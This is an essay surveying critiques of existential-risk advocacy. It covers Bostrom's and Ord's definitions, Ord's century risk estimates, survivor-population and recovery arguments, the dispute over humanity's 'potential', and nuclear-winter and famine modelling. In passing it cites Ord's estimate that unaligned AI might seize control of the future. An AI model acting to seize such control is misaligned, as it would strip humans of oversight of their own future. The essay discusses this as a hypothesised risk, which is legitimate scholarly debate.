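# Critiques of existential risk advocacy: overstated dangers, impractical remedies and misplaced attention

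## The case for prioritising existential risk and the four objections to it

Existential risk is the risk that some event will end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. Since the early 2000s a small field of philosophers, scientists and policy researchers has studied such risks, and many of its members argue that reducing them should be a leading priority for governments and donors. The risks they study include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence. Critics, some of whom work in the field, argue that these dangers are less severe than claimed, that they are less likely, that little can be done about them, or that the money spent on reducing them would do more good elsewhere.

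In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) divide the history of existential risk studies into three overlapping waves. The first grew out of transhumanism, the hope that technology will let people overcome their biological limits. The second came with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and with longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The third draws on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and focuses less on ethics. Most of the advocacy that critics attack belongs to the first two waves.

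### What the terms mean

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote the founding definition of existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and reserved "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal. The bad outcome must either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons does not qualify, and in his view a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan does not either, because humanity could recover from both.

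Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) kept the core of the definition but required the extinction to be premature and the lost potential to be for desirable development. It also took "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens*, so a species that evolved or engineered itself into something else would not necessarily have suffered a catastrophe. Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, defined an existential catastrophe more briefly in his book *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an irreversible collapse or an inescapable dystopia.

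Extinction risk is the part of existential risk in which every human dies. Global catastrophic risk is broader. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), finds no single crisp definition of it and reports two thresholds, one of 10 million deaths (or 10 trillion dollars of damage) and the other of a tenth of the world's population. Covid-19 killed more than 25 million people, on the figure that Ord used in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), a talk about how the risks had changed since his book. That is well above the lower threshold but far below the higher one, and Ord says flatly that the pandemic was not an existential risk. Some scholars think the bar for existential risk is in the wrong place, and *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls it "incredibly and unnecessarily high".

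### From Bostrom's list to Ord's numbers

Bostrom's 2002 list was very broad. He ranked eleven causes of "bangs", his name for sudden extinctions, roughly from most to least probable. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, imagining that someone releases microscopic self-copying machines that eat the biosphere. Nuclear war came second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that humanity might unknowingly be living in came third. The rest, in order, were badly programmed superintelligence, an engineered virus, a nanotechnology accident, something unforeseen, a physics experiment gone wrong, natural disease, an asteroid or comet, and runaway global warming.

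Bostrom's other categories are stranger. In a "crunch", people survive but never reach a more advanced stage, perhaps because they have used up the easily mined coal and metals, or because a world government halts technical progress. He also listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning a decline in intelligence caused by differences in birth rates, though he judged the process far too slow to matter. A "shriek" is an advanced future that achieves only a small part of what would be desirable, for instance under a single uploaded mind or a permanent totalitarian regime. "Whimpers" are slow endings, such as the gradual evolution of human values into something worthless, or conquest by aliens. His subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%.

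Much of this catalogue could be called far-fetched, even though Bostrom had already narrowed it. He left out supernovae, solar flares, supervolcanoes and biodiversity loss because he thought they were too unlikely to wipe out humanity, and he thought hostile aliens could be left to later generations.

Eighteen years later, in 2020, Ord estimated the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years. The table gives his estimates, most of which appear in a database that Aird (2020) compiled. The figures for unforeseen hazards and other environmental damage come from a companion essay by Aird, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020). The total for natural hazards comes from an interview with Ord in AlterNet, *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020).

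| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks (dystopia, nanotechnology and others) | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
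| All natural risks together (supervolcanoes, asteroids, exploding stars) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Total | 1 in 6 | about 17% |

The rows add up to about 19%, or just under 18% if the hazards are independent, which is close enough to a rounded 1 in 6. Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. He puts the risk from supervolcanoes, which Bostrom had dropped, at 1 in 10,000, which is nearly all of the natural total. His figure for asteroids, which Bostrom had kept, is 1 in a million. Ord argues that the natural total is low because our species has survived roughly 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1% risk in each of them, the odds of getting this far would be about two in a billion.

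AI and engineered pandemics together account for 70% to 80% of Ord's total risk, depending on whether one divides by the sum of his individual estimates or by his rounded total of 1 in 6. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and hazards from volcanoes to exploding stars together contribute about a third of one percentage point. Proving all of these harmless would still leave the total at about 1 in 6. Much of the criticism that treats the listed risks as equally serious therefore makes a point Ord already accepts, that most of the familiar ones are small.

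The large estimates also have the least checkable evidence behind them. The rows for "unforeseen" and "other" human-made risks add up to more than five percentage points, and there is no evidence to weigh about a hazard that nobody has thought of. Aird points out that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions a slow handover of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones, and it is unclear whether his 1 in 10 estimate for AI includes them.

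In his February 2024 talk, Ord repeated his main estimates and declined to issue new ones, because he had rounded them, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were no longer following the worst of the standard scenarios and climate scientists had narrowed their range for how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction had withdrawn. He called the picture for pandemics and AI mixed. On AI, he thought the race between companies was bad, the new interest from governments was good, and the effects of the shift to language models were uncertain.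 AI changes quickly, so that assessment may now be out of date.

Part of the new interest came from the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023. Its signatories held that preventing AI from wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", and they named pandemics and nuclear war as dangers of the same order. Hundreds of people signed, including more than 100 professors of AI, the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no probability, mechanism or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. The signatures are good evidence that the worry had become respectable, but rather weak evidence of how large the danger is. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that many other research leaders consider human extinction from AI highly unlikely.

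### The argument and where critics attack it

Laid out in steps, the advocates' case for working on any particular threat needs four premises:

1. The threat could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects.
2. The probability that it will do so is not negligible.
3. Effort can reduce that probability.
4. The reduction is worth more than what the same effort would achieve elsewhere.

Critics can object to each premise by arguing that the threat is not existential, that it is implausible, that the remedy is impractical, or that the effort is misallocated. A threat has to withstand all four objections to justify priority, and different threats fail on different ones. A large enough asteroid could plausibly kill everyone, but the chance of one hitting this century is tiny. Nuclear war is far more likely but much less certain to kill everyone. The advocates' general case holds as long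 as at least one threat withstands all four objections, so refuting the weaker examples does limited damage to it. A critic who rejects the priority altogether has to refute at least one premise for every threat, including AI.

Critics who object that a threat is not existential accept that it may be horrific. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across all the environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Ord himself concedes that there is no known scientific pathway from a war with today's nuclear arsenals to human extinction. Bostrom answered this objection in 2002 by arguing that a nuclear war qualifies as an existential risk as long as nobody can be sure that it would not exterminate humankind. That is fair, but if uncertainty is enough to classify a threat as an existential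 risk, the classification doesn't show that the threat is likely, and the case for prioritising it depends entirely on its probability.

The disagreement there is huge. Fodor (2020), in a critical review of Ord's book, put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% over the century, 200 times lower than Ord's figure, and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, more than 16,000 times lower. According to Aird, Fodor offered these figures to show how far he and Ord disagreed, and did not want anyone to take them very seriously. His AI figure also covers only one route to catastrophe. David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and shares many of the advocates' methods, has written a long series of essays arguing that they exaggerate one risk after another. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that anyone with an imagination can keep inventing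 doomsday scenarios, and that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a will to dominate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that large language models lead to general intelligence.

Advocates themselves also disagree about the probability. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, put existential risk in the 21st century at about 1%, around the time Ord estimated 17% for the next hundred years. Bostrom had written in 2002 that even 1% would deserve very serious attention, given the stakes. To defeat the premise about probability, a critic therefore has to show that the risk is too small to matter, not just that Ord's total is several times too high. Whether any probability is that small depends on how much weight one gives to the future.

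The objection that remedies are impractical has had less attention than it deserves. In discussing climate change, Ord distinguishes between estimates of risk that fall because people did something, such as lowering emissions, and estimates that fall because people learned the danger had never been so large, as when the range for the planet's response to carbon dioxide narrowed. Only the first kind of fall shows that effort works. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a normal technology that will spread through society over decades, and that attempts to confine it to a few trusted hands would be brittle. They would rather make institutions resilient to its misuse.

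The argument's moral force comes from its last premise. Bostrom borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the worse one prevents all later generations from existing. Bostrom concludes that altruists should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe. Thorstad replies that high risk can weaken the argument, because if the danger stays high century after century, surviving this one adds less to humanity's expected future than advocates suppose. Émile Torres, a philosopher who co-wrote the history of the field quoted above, attacks longtermism itself as an ideology, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru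 objects to extinction warnings from the people who have put billions into AI companies. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered complaints of this sort by saying that societies can manage several risks at once.

Few of these critics are unconcerned about the future. Torres and SJ Beard describe an emerging scientific consensus that our species is in the most perilous moment of its 300,000-year history. Pinker regards nuclear war and climate change as serious problems, and Marcus has called for strict regulation of AI. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, object to what they call the field's techno-utopian approach. They say its founders defined what humanity stands to lose in terms of a particular vision of a high-technology future, and that the public had no say in it. They want a more democratic field with a wider range of methods.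 Kemp and other colleagues have also argued, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, that the worst cases of climate change, one of the smaller risks in Ord's estimates, remain "dangerously unexplored".

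## What makes a catastrophe existential

A disaster that killed 99.99% of the world's roughly 8 billion people would leave about 800,000 alive. Even so, it might not be an existential catastrophe. That would depend on whether the survivors could feed themselves, find each other and raise children, and on what their descendants built.

### How hard it is to kill everyone

A species' minimum viable population is the smallest number of individuals that can sustain it. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the aftermath of civilisational collapse with funding from the Forethought Foundation, puts the figure for humans at 100 to 1,000, provided the sexes are reasonably balanced. The 800,000 survivors would be at least 800 times that minimum. A disaster would have to kill all but one in every 8 million people to reduce humanity to 1,000.

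Rodriguez's range for the minimum population is loose, and it covers genetic diversity, not whether a group could survive a failed harvest. A sceptic could reasonably demand a much larger minimum, but even if it were 10,000, there would be 80 times as many survivors as needed. Rodriguez adds that a population can fall below the minimum and still recover. The 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of several inherited diseases. Those 350 people lived among much larger societies, so the example offers some reassurance about inbreeding but doesn't show that such a small group could survive alone after a catastrophe.

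It also matters how the survivors cluster. Suppose they live in n separate groups, each group has a probability p of dying out, and the fate of one group has no bearing on the others. The chance that every group dies out is then p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. Rodriguez uses this formula to ask how pessimistic one would have to be to expect extinction. For 800,000 survivors it gives results like these:

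| Number of groups | People in each | Chance that any one group dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,000 | 99% | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 | 10,000 | 90% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 99% | 92% |
| 8 | 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

She thinks 90% is the highest believable failure rate for a group of 10,000, and 80% for a group of 100,000.

The calculation depends on the assumption that the groups fail independently. If there is a 5% chance of something that kills every group, such as a pathogen that persists in wild animals or a cold spell that ruins harvests on every continent, then the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that any such link between groups would make her results too optimistic. She expects the links to be weak, because survivors would live in different climates with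 little travel between them. She is more worried about a disaster that leaves only one small region habitable, such as part of Australia.

Overall, she judges extinction within about a generation "exceedingly unlikely" after a disaster that killed half of humanity but left infrastructure and climate intact. She calls it "very unlikely" after one that killed 90% and badly damaged both, and "fairly unlikely" after one that killed 99.99%. She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not at between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

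Rodriguez is optimistic largely because survivors would inherit the supplies of the dead. For 800,000 people, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last 50 years, so the limit is how fast they spoil. She expects survivors to have a decade or more to learn to farm and fish. The fate of some stranded explorers is evidence against her view. More than 100 men on the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for millennia, because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez answers that survivors would have knives, lighters and libraries, and that she found nearly all the techniques such explorers lacked in a popular survival handbook. Survivors would still need practice to use those techniques successfully.

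The survivors would also have to find each other. If they lived in bands of ten scattered evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. This estimate doesn't account for oceans and mountains, and it assumes that frightened survivors would seek each other out.

*Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview by 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation where she by then worked, suggests that she may have spent more time on this question than anyone else. The working times she logs in her essay total between 13 and 23 hours. Her conclusion may well be right, but researchers have barely begun to test it. ÓhÉigeartaigh reaches a similar view in his peer-reviewed survey, where he calls total extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats in combination. If "existential" meant "kills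 everyone", critics could exclude most familiar disasters.

### Collapse, recovery and dystopia

An existential catastrophe can be an extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia. In an unrecoverable collapse, some people survive, but neither they nor their descendants ever rebuild civilisation. In a permanent dystopia, civilisation continues in a form that makes most lives bad or loses most of what is worth having. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that some dystopias could arrive with little bloodshed, whereas an unrecoverable collapse would probably kill a great many people. Counting survivors therefore has no bearing on dystopia. For collapse, it establishes only that somebody would be left to rebuild, and Rodriguez deliberately set aside whether they would succeed.

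The historical record on recovery from catastrophe is mostly encouraging. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and about a tenth of the world's population. It did little lasting harm to Europe's economic and technological development, and the population recovered within two centuries. In 1945 the atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and damaged or destroyed 90% of the buildings. A limited train service was running within days, and the city regained its former population in about a decade. Rome took far longer to recover. It had more than a million inhabitants in antiquity, declined dramatically in the fifth century, and did not pass that peak until the 1930s.

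In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that humanity would probably industrialise again even after losing 99% of its people. That would leave 80 million, about as many as lived in 2500 BC, but they would have machines to copy and libraries to consult. Fuel would be a serious obstacle, because the survivors would probably need easily mined coal to get started and the world is now using it up.

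None of these cases tests recovery from a global collapse. Hiroshima had a country around it that could send food and engineers. Europe after the Black Death kept its farms, roads and institutions, and most of its people knew how to grow food. Societies elsewhere carried on when Rome fell, but a worldwide collapse would leave no such neighbours. No collapse on record killed more than a fifth of the world's population. The Americas are probably the closest parallel in severity. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases carried by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population there. Many peoples survived, but the colonists took their land, so nobody can tell how far their societies would have recovered if left alone.

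In his chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), edited by Miguel Centeno and colleagues, Haydn Belfield considers it unlikely that a collapse would end in extinction or that survivors would never rebuild, though he rules out neither. He thinks it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. People might rebuild the power stations but live under much worse systems than the ones they had lost.

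There is even less evidence about dystopia, because no tyranny has ever ruled the whole world. A totalitarian takeover would be existential only if it were permanent, and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that people living just after one could not be sure that it was.

### The dispute over humanity's potential

Collapse and dystopia count as existential because Bostrom and Ord define the term by the loss of humanity's potential, and critics object to what "potential" implies. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) imagine people who live sustainably and fairly for a billion years but make no major technological progress. They argue that Bostrom's definition makes this future an existential catastrophe, in the same class as extinction through nuclear war. Bostrom's 2013 paper firmly supports their reading, since it treats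 a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as existential. He defines technological maturity as roughly the highest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve.

Whether staying on Earth would be an existential catastrophe depends on which lives one counts. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth, and Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives if it spreads across the universe and turns matter into computers. Someone who adds up welfare and counts every simulated life must conclude that a future on Earth, however pleasant, would achieve only about one part in 10⁴² of what was possible. Someone who agrees on every fact but sees no loss in simulated people never existing will conclude that nothing terrible has happened.

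Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people share the first view. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They accept that an unpopular theory may still be true, but think it risky for researchers who speak for all of humanity to rely on one.

Torres, in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, separates two meanings of "existential risk". The everyday meaning is that everybody dies, which Torres thinks anyone should care about. The other is the loss of a space-faring, posthuman future, which Torres regards as no loss at all. But Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, in *Endgame Philosophy*, quote an earlier definition by Torres that is based on exploiting humanity's "cosmic endowment".

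Schuster and Woods object that defining existential catastrophe by humanity's potential makes posthuman futures seem obligatory, so that anything less counts as failure. They also argue that setting the threshold at the whole species excludes genocide, even though genocide ends the existence of a people and aims to remake what it is to be human. This is a fair point about the word "existential", but it does not show that genocide threatens the survival of the species. A permanent, worldwide genocidal regime would already qualify under the definition as a dystopia.

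Advocates can reply that they do not need the technological vision, because extinction is bad on almost any moral view. Cremer and Kemp partly grant this, noting that people who hold other moral theories can appeal to obligations between generations or to the virtues of a civilisation. But Greaves points out that philosophers dispute whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, or even bad at all. It plainly is if the goodness of the world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. The answer is less clear for those who care about how people fare, not how many come to exist, or who give strong priority to preventing suffering. Some think that humans harm other animals so much that the world would be better off without us.

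Nearly all of these people would still condemn the killing of 8 billion people. But if only people already alive matter, going from 99.99% dead to 100% dead adds 800,000 deaths to almost 8 billion, an increase of about 0.01%. People can therefore agree that extinction is terrible without agreeing that it is categorically worse than other catastrophes, which advocates need to show to justify giving it special priority.

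Greaves looks for a definition that does not depend on technology. She starts with the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life from Earth, but finds this too narrow because it leaves out a war that permanently reduces humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, a lasting world tyranny, and climate change that permanently lowers the number of people the planet can support. She therefore explores definitions that include any event about as bad as premature extinction or worse. She concedes that this benchmark works only for people who think extinction is enormously bad, and that others would need a different one.

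Replacing "potential" with "value" in the definition makes the disagreement explicit, because someone still has to judge what a future is worth. Cremer and Kemp would rather study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are good. This is workable for extinction, where one can count survivors, but much harder for dystopia, because identifying one requires some view of what makes a society bad.

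### When a survivable disaster leads to a fatal one

Instead of stretching the definition, advocates can better answer the "not existential" objection by arguing that a disaster that leaves most people alive may still raise the chance that a later one kills everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world so damaged by nuclear war that it cannot mount a mission to deflect an asteroid. Something similar may have happened to the dinosaurs, since the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago hit an environment already stressed by huge volcanic eruptions.

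Researchers use the term "risk factor" for a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. In a cascade, one failure causes the next, as when a power cut stops a city's water pumps and food deliveries. Rodriguez describes an experiment in which people ran imaginary power companies that each supplied ten cities. Some players could send surplus power from one city to another, which let them cut costs by keeping smaller reserves. In simulations, their systems were 35 times more likely to fail in all ten cities at once.

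A risk factor can add to existential risk even if it could never kill everyone itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a great war has a 20% chance of happening this century and would raise the chance of a later existential catastrophe from 2% to 3%. The prospect of war then adds 0.2 percentage points to existential risk, twice Ord's estimate for nuclear war. This result depends on the rise from 2% to 3%, which nobody knows how to measure. A war might even lower the risk by destroying the laboratories that would have built the fatal technology, or by frightening governments into taking precautions.

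The same reasoning can make even a trivial act an existential catastrophe. Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Suppose you help a stranger across the road, and the small delay changes which people meet and which children they have, leading a century later to a permanent world dictatorship. On that definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange, since nobody could have foreseen the outcome and refusing to help might just as easily have ended in disaster, but she doesn't find it obviously wrong. She suggests that one solution is to judge an event by the loss of expected value, meaning value weighted by probability, instead of by its actual outcome. Helping the stranger would then not count, and a war would count only if there were good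 reason to expect it to do humanity's long-term prospects more harm than good.

Recessions, bad harvests and disputed elections all weaken governments a little. If any such weakening is enough to make a disaster existential, neither a low death toll nor evidence of recovery could show that a disaster was not existential. Advocates can keep the claim open to refutation by naming the later hazard, explaining how the earlier disaster makes it likelier or deadlier, and estimating the net increase in risk, at least roughly. In the asteroid example, the mechanism is clear but the increase is tiny. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids at one in a million this century, so a war that doubled it would add only another one in a million. Advocates must also avoid counting the same catastrophe twice, under both the engineered virus that caused it and the earlier war that made it possible.

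ÓhÉigeartaigh finds it unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly cause extinction, but thinks their likelihood and direct toll already justify strong efforts to prevent them. He adds that a civilisation that avoids them will have more resources and better institutions for dealing with anything worse.

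## Whether nuclear war or climate change could end humanity

Ord gave nuclear war and climate change each a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Either could kill an enormous number of people. Whether nuclear war could kill everyone depends largely on how much smoke burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere. For climate change, the answer depends on how hot the planet could get and how the heat would affect societies already under strain.

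### From burning cities to failed harvests

The explosions of a nuclear war would kill a small minority of humanity, about one in twenty people (360 million) in the largest war discussed below. Human extinction would therefore depend on the war's later effects on people far from the targets, above all on their food supply.

Nuclear bombs set cities alight, and the fires produce soot, which hot air carries upwards. Rain washes most of the soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. Soot absorbs sunlight, so it warms the air around it and rises further, while the ground below gets darker and colder and rainfall declines. Harvests then fail in countries that took no part in the war, and governments that still have food may refuse to export it.

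Scientists worked out this sequence in the early 1980s. In *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, Toon, Robock and Turco (2008) credit Paul Crutzen and John Birks with the idea that smoke from a nuclear war would do severe environmental damage. Toon, Turco and other colleagues extended it into the theory of "nuclear winter", published in 1983. The early forecasts were of twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer.

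By 1986 other researchers were scaling those forecasts down. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, recounts how a series of large studies softened the most extreme predictions of freezing but still predicted catastrophic cooling after a war between the superpowers. Critics of existential risk advocacy can fairly cite this as a case of scientists overstating a danger, but it is a limited one because the milder forecasts were still disastrous.

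### How many people would starve

In 2022, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues published a much-cited estimate of how much food each country would have left after a nuclear war, and ÓhÉigeartaigh uses the estimate in his survey of extinction risks. They modelled six wars, each producing a different quantity of soot. They put the soot into a climate model, then used the resulting weather in models of crops and fisheries. The first five wars are between India and Pakistan. The sixth includes attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan and three countries in western Europe.

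| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

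Five million tonnes of soot would cool farmland by up to 1.5 °C and cut the calories from the world's main crops by 7%. With 150 million tonnes, farmland would cool by almost 15 °C and those calories would fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. For comparison, the world as a whole was about 5 °C colder in the last ice age than it is now.

The last column depends heavily on what people do with the remaining food. Xia and colleagues assume that the world eats its stores in the first year and that all international trade in food stops. In their model, each country then diverts half of its animal feed grain to people and feeds as many of them as it can about 1,900 calories a day, enough to keep them alive, while giving the rest no food.

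The halt in trade accounts for much of the result. In the same model, stopping trade without any war would leave about 5% of the world's people, or roughly 350 million, without enough food. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war, where people eat some of the feed grain. If countries shared food equally, there would be enough for everyone in the smallest war. There would be just enough even with 47 million tonnes of soot, if people ate all the feed grain and households wasted no food.

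Such generosity is hard to imagine, given that more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020 even though the world produced more than enough food. But the calculation shows that many of the 2.5 billion deaths in that war would result from how people responded to the shortage, and a climate model cannot predict that response.

Other omissions push the estimate in both directions, and nobody knows which set matters more. Xia and colleagues leave out foods that people could produce without sunlight and farmers who switch to hardier crops. They also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and the extra ultraviolet light that would reach crops through a damaged ozone layer.

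Even the worst of these wars would not cause extinction within the period studied. The study covered countries with a combined population of 6.7 billion in 2010. Subtracting those killed directly and those who starve leaves about a billion people, more than a thousand times the 800,000 survivors whose prospects Rodriguez examined. Australia does comparatively well because it relies largely on its own wheat, which the cold would damage less there than elsewhere. The final toll could be much higher, however, because the count stops at the end of the second year, just before harvests reach their lowest point, and the cold lasts for more than a decade.

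### The size of the arsenals

The largest war in the table uses 4,400 weapons, more than all the warheads now deployed on missiles or with operational forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that 4,012 of the world's 12,187 warheads were deployed in January 2026 (The Korea Herald, *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*). Russia has about 5,420 warheads and the United States about 5,042, according to the SIPRI figures in LB.ua's *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026), so the two could reach 4,400 by bringing weapons out of storage.

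Countries might not fire that many weapons. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress commissioned, proposes assuming 2,000 warheads for a large war between major powers and 150 for a regional one. Its committee thought it more realistic to assume that a country would use about half of its arsenal than all of it. Xia's figure of more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan requires at least 250 weapons, each with nearly seven times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. That figure comes from the top of the range, but people often quote it as the expected result of any such war.

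The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s, but the decline may be ending. The total still fell slightly in 2025, as the United States and Russia dismantled retired weapons, but the number deployed rose by 100. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), its expiry left the two countries without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years.

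Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were not holding arms control talks. In November, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the presidents of Russia, China and the United States had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but even if the report is accurate, such a statement does not limit any weapons.

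### The dispute over how high the soot would rise

All six of Xia's scenarios begin with the soot already high in the atmosphere. Whether it would get there is the most disputed step in the argument. Most of the dispute concerns a small war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares the two main studies of such a war.

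In the first simulation, from 2014, Mills and colleagues put 5 million tonnes of soot directly into the air at about 9 to 13.5 kilometres. Within a couple of weeks, 60% to 70% of it had reached the stratosphere. Average surface temperatures fell to their lowest in a thousand years, frosts shortened the growing season by up to 40 days, and populated regions lost 20% to 50% of their ozone.

Reisner, D'Angelo, Koo and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the fires directly. They worked mainly at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first nuclear weapons. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than Mills had assumed, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. They found a small cooling that lasted at most about five years, and no nuclear winter.

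The two groups used the same climate model. When Reisner's group started it with the amount and height of soot that Mills had chosen, they got similar cooling. The groups disagree about what happens in the first hours, while the cities burn.

Much of the argument is about fuel. Reisner's group were reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target, so they simulated a fire in a suburb of Atlanta. Alan Robock and colleagues objected that the suburb held far too little fuel for a firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single column of rising air. A firestorm needs about 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre, and they calculated that the suburb had 0.14 grams in the area that a bomb of this size would set alight. They also objected that the simulation ran for only 40 minutes, whereas the wartime fires in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for hours. Their other objection was that it used dry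 air. In moist air, water condensing in the smoke cloud releases heat, which can carry the smoke higher.

When Reisner's group ran the fires again with 4 grams of fuel instead of 1, the soot only doubled. With 72 grams, roughly what a dense South Asian city might hold, it increased about sixfold. The fire used up its oxygen, so most of the extra fuel made little difference. The group added that their method had counted all the burned fuel as soot, which they thought overstated the total by a factor of 10 to 100. Correcting for this would reduce the sixfold figure, about 22 million tonnes, to between 0.2 and 2.2 million, less than half of what Mills had assumed.

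They admitted that they had not simulated a firestorm, but thought one unlikely in cities built largely of concrete, where collapsed buildings would smother the flames. The atomic bombings of 1945 are not a clear guide. Hiroshima, where most buildings were wooden, had a firestorm, but Nagasaki did not, probably because of its uneven ground.

The reply about fuel is fairly convincing, at least until someone tests it with a different fire model. The reply about moisture is weaker. Reisner's group said rain from the smoke cloud might remove as much soot as the extra heat lifted. That is possible, but they had not modelled it, and smoke from Canadian forest fires did reach the stratosphere in 2017.

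Xia and colleagues cite such fires as proof that sunlight can warm smoke and lift it, while Reisner's group cites them as a sign that even very large fires have little effect on the climate. But the recent fires in Canada and Australia each produced at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest war in Xia's table, so both groups are extrapolating a long way.

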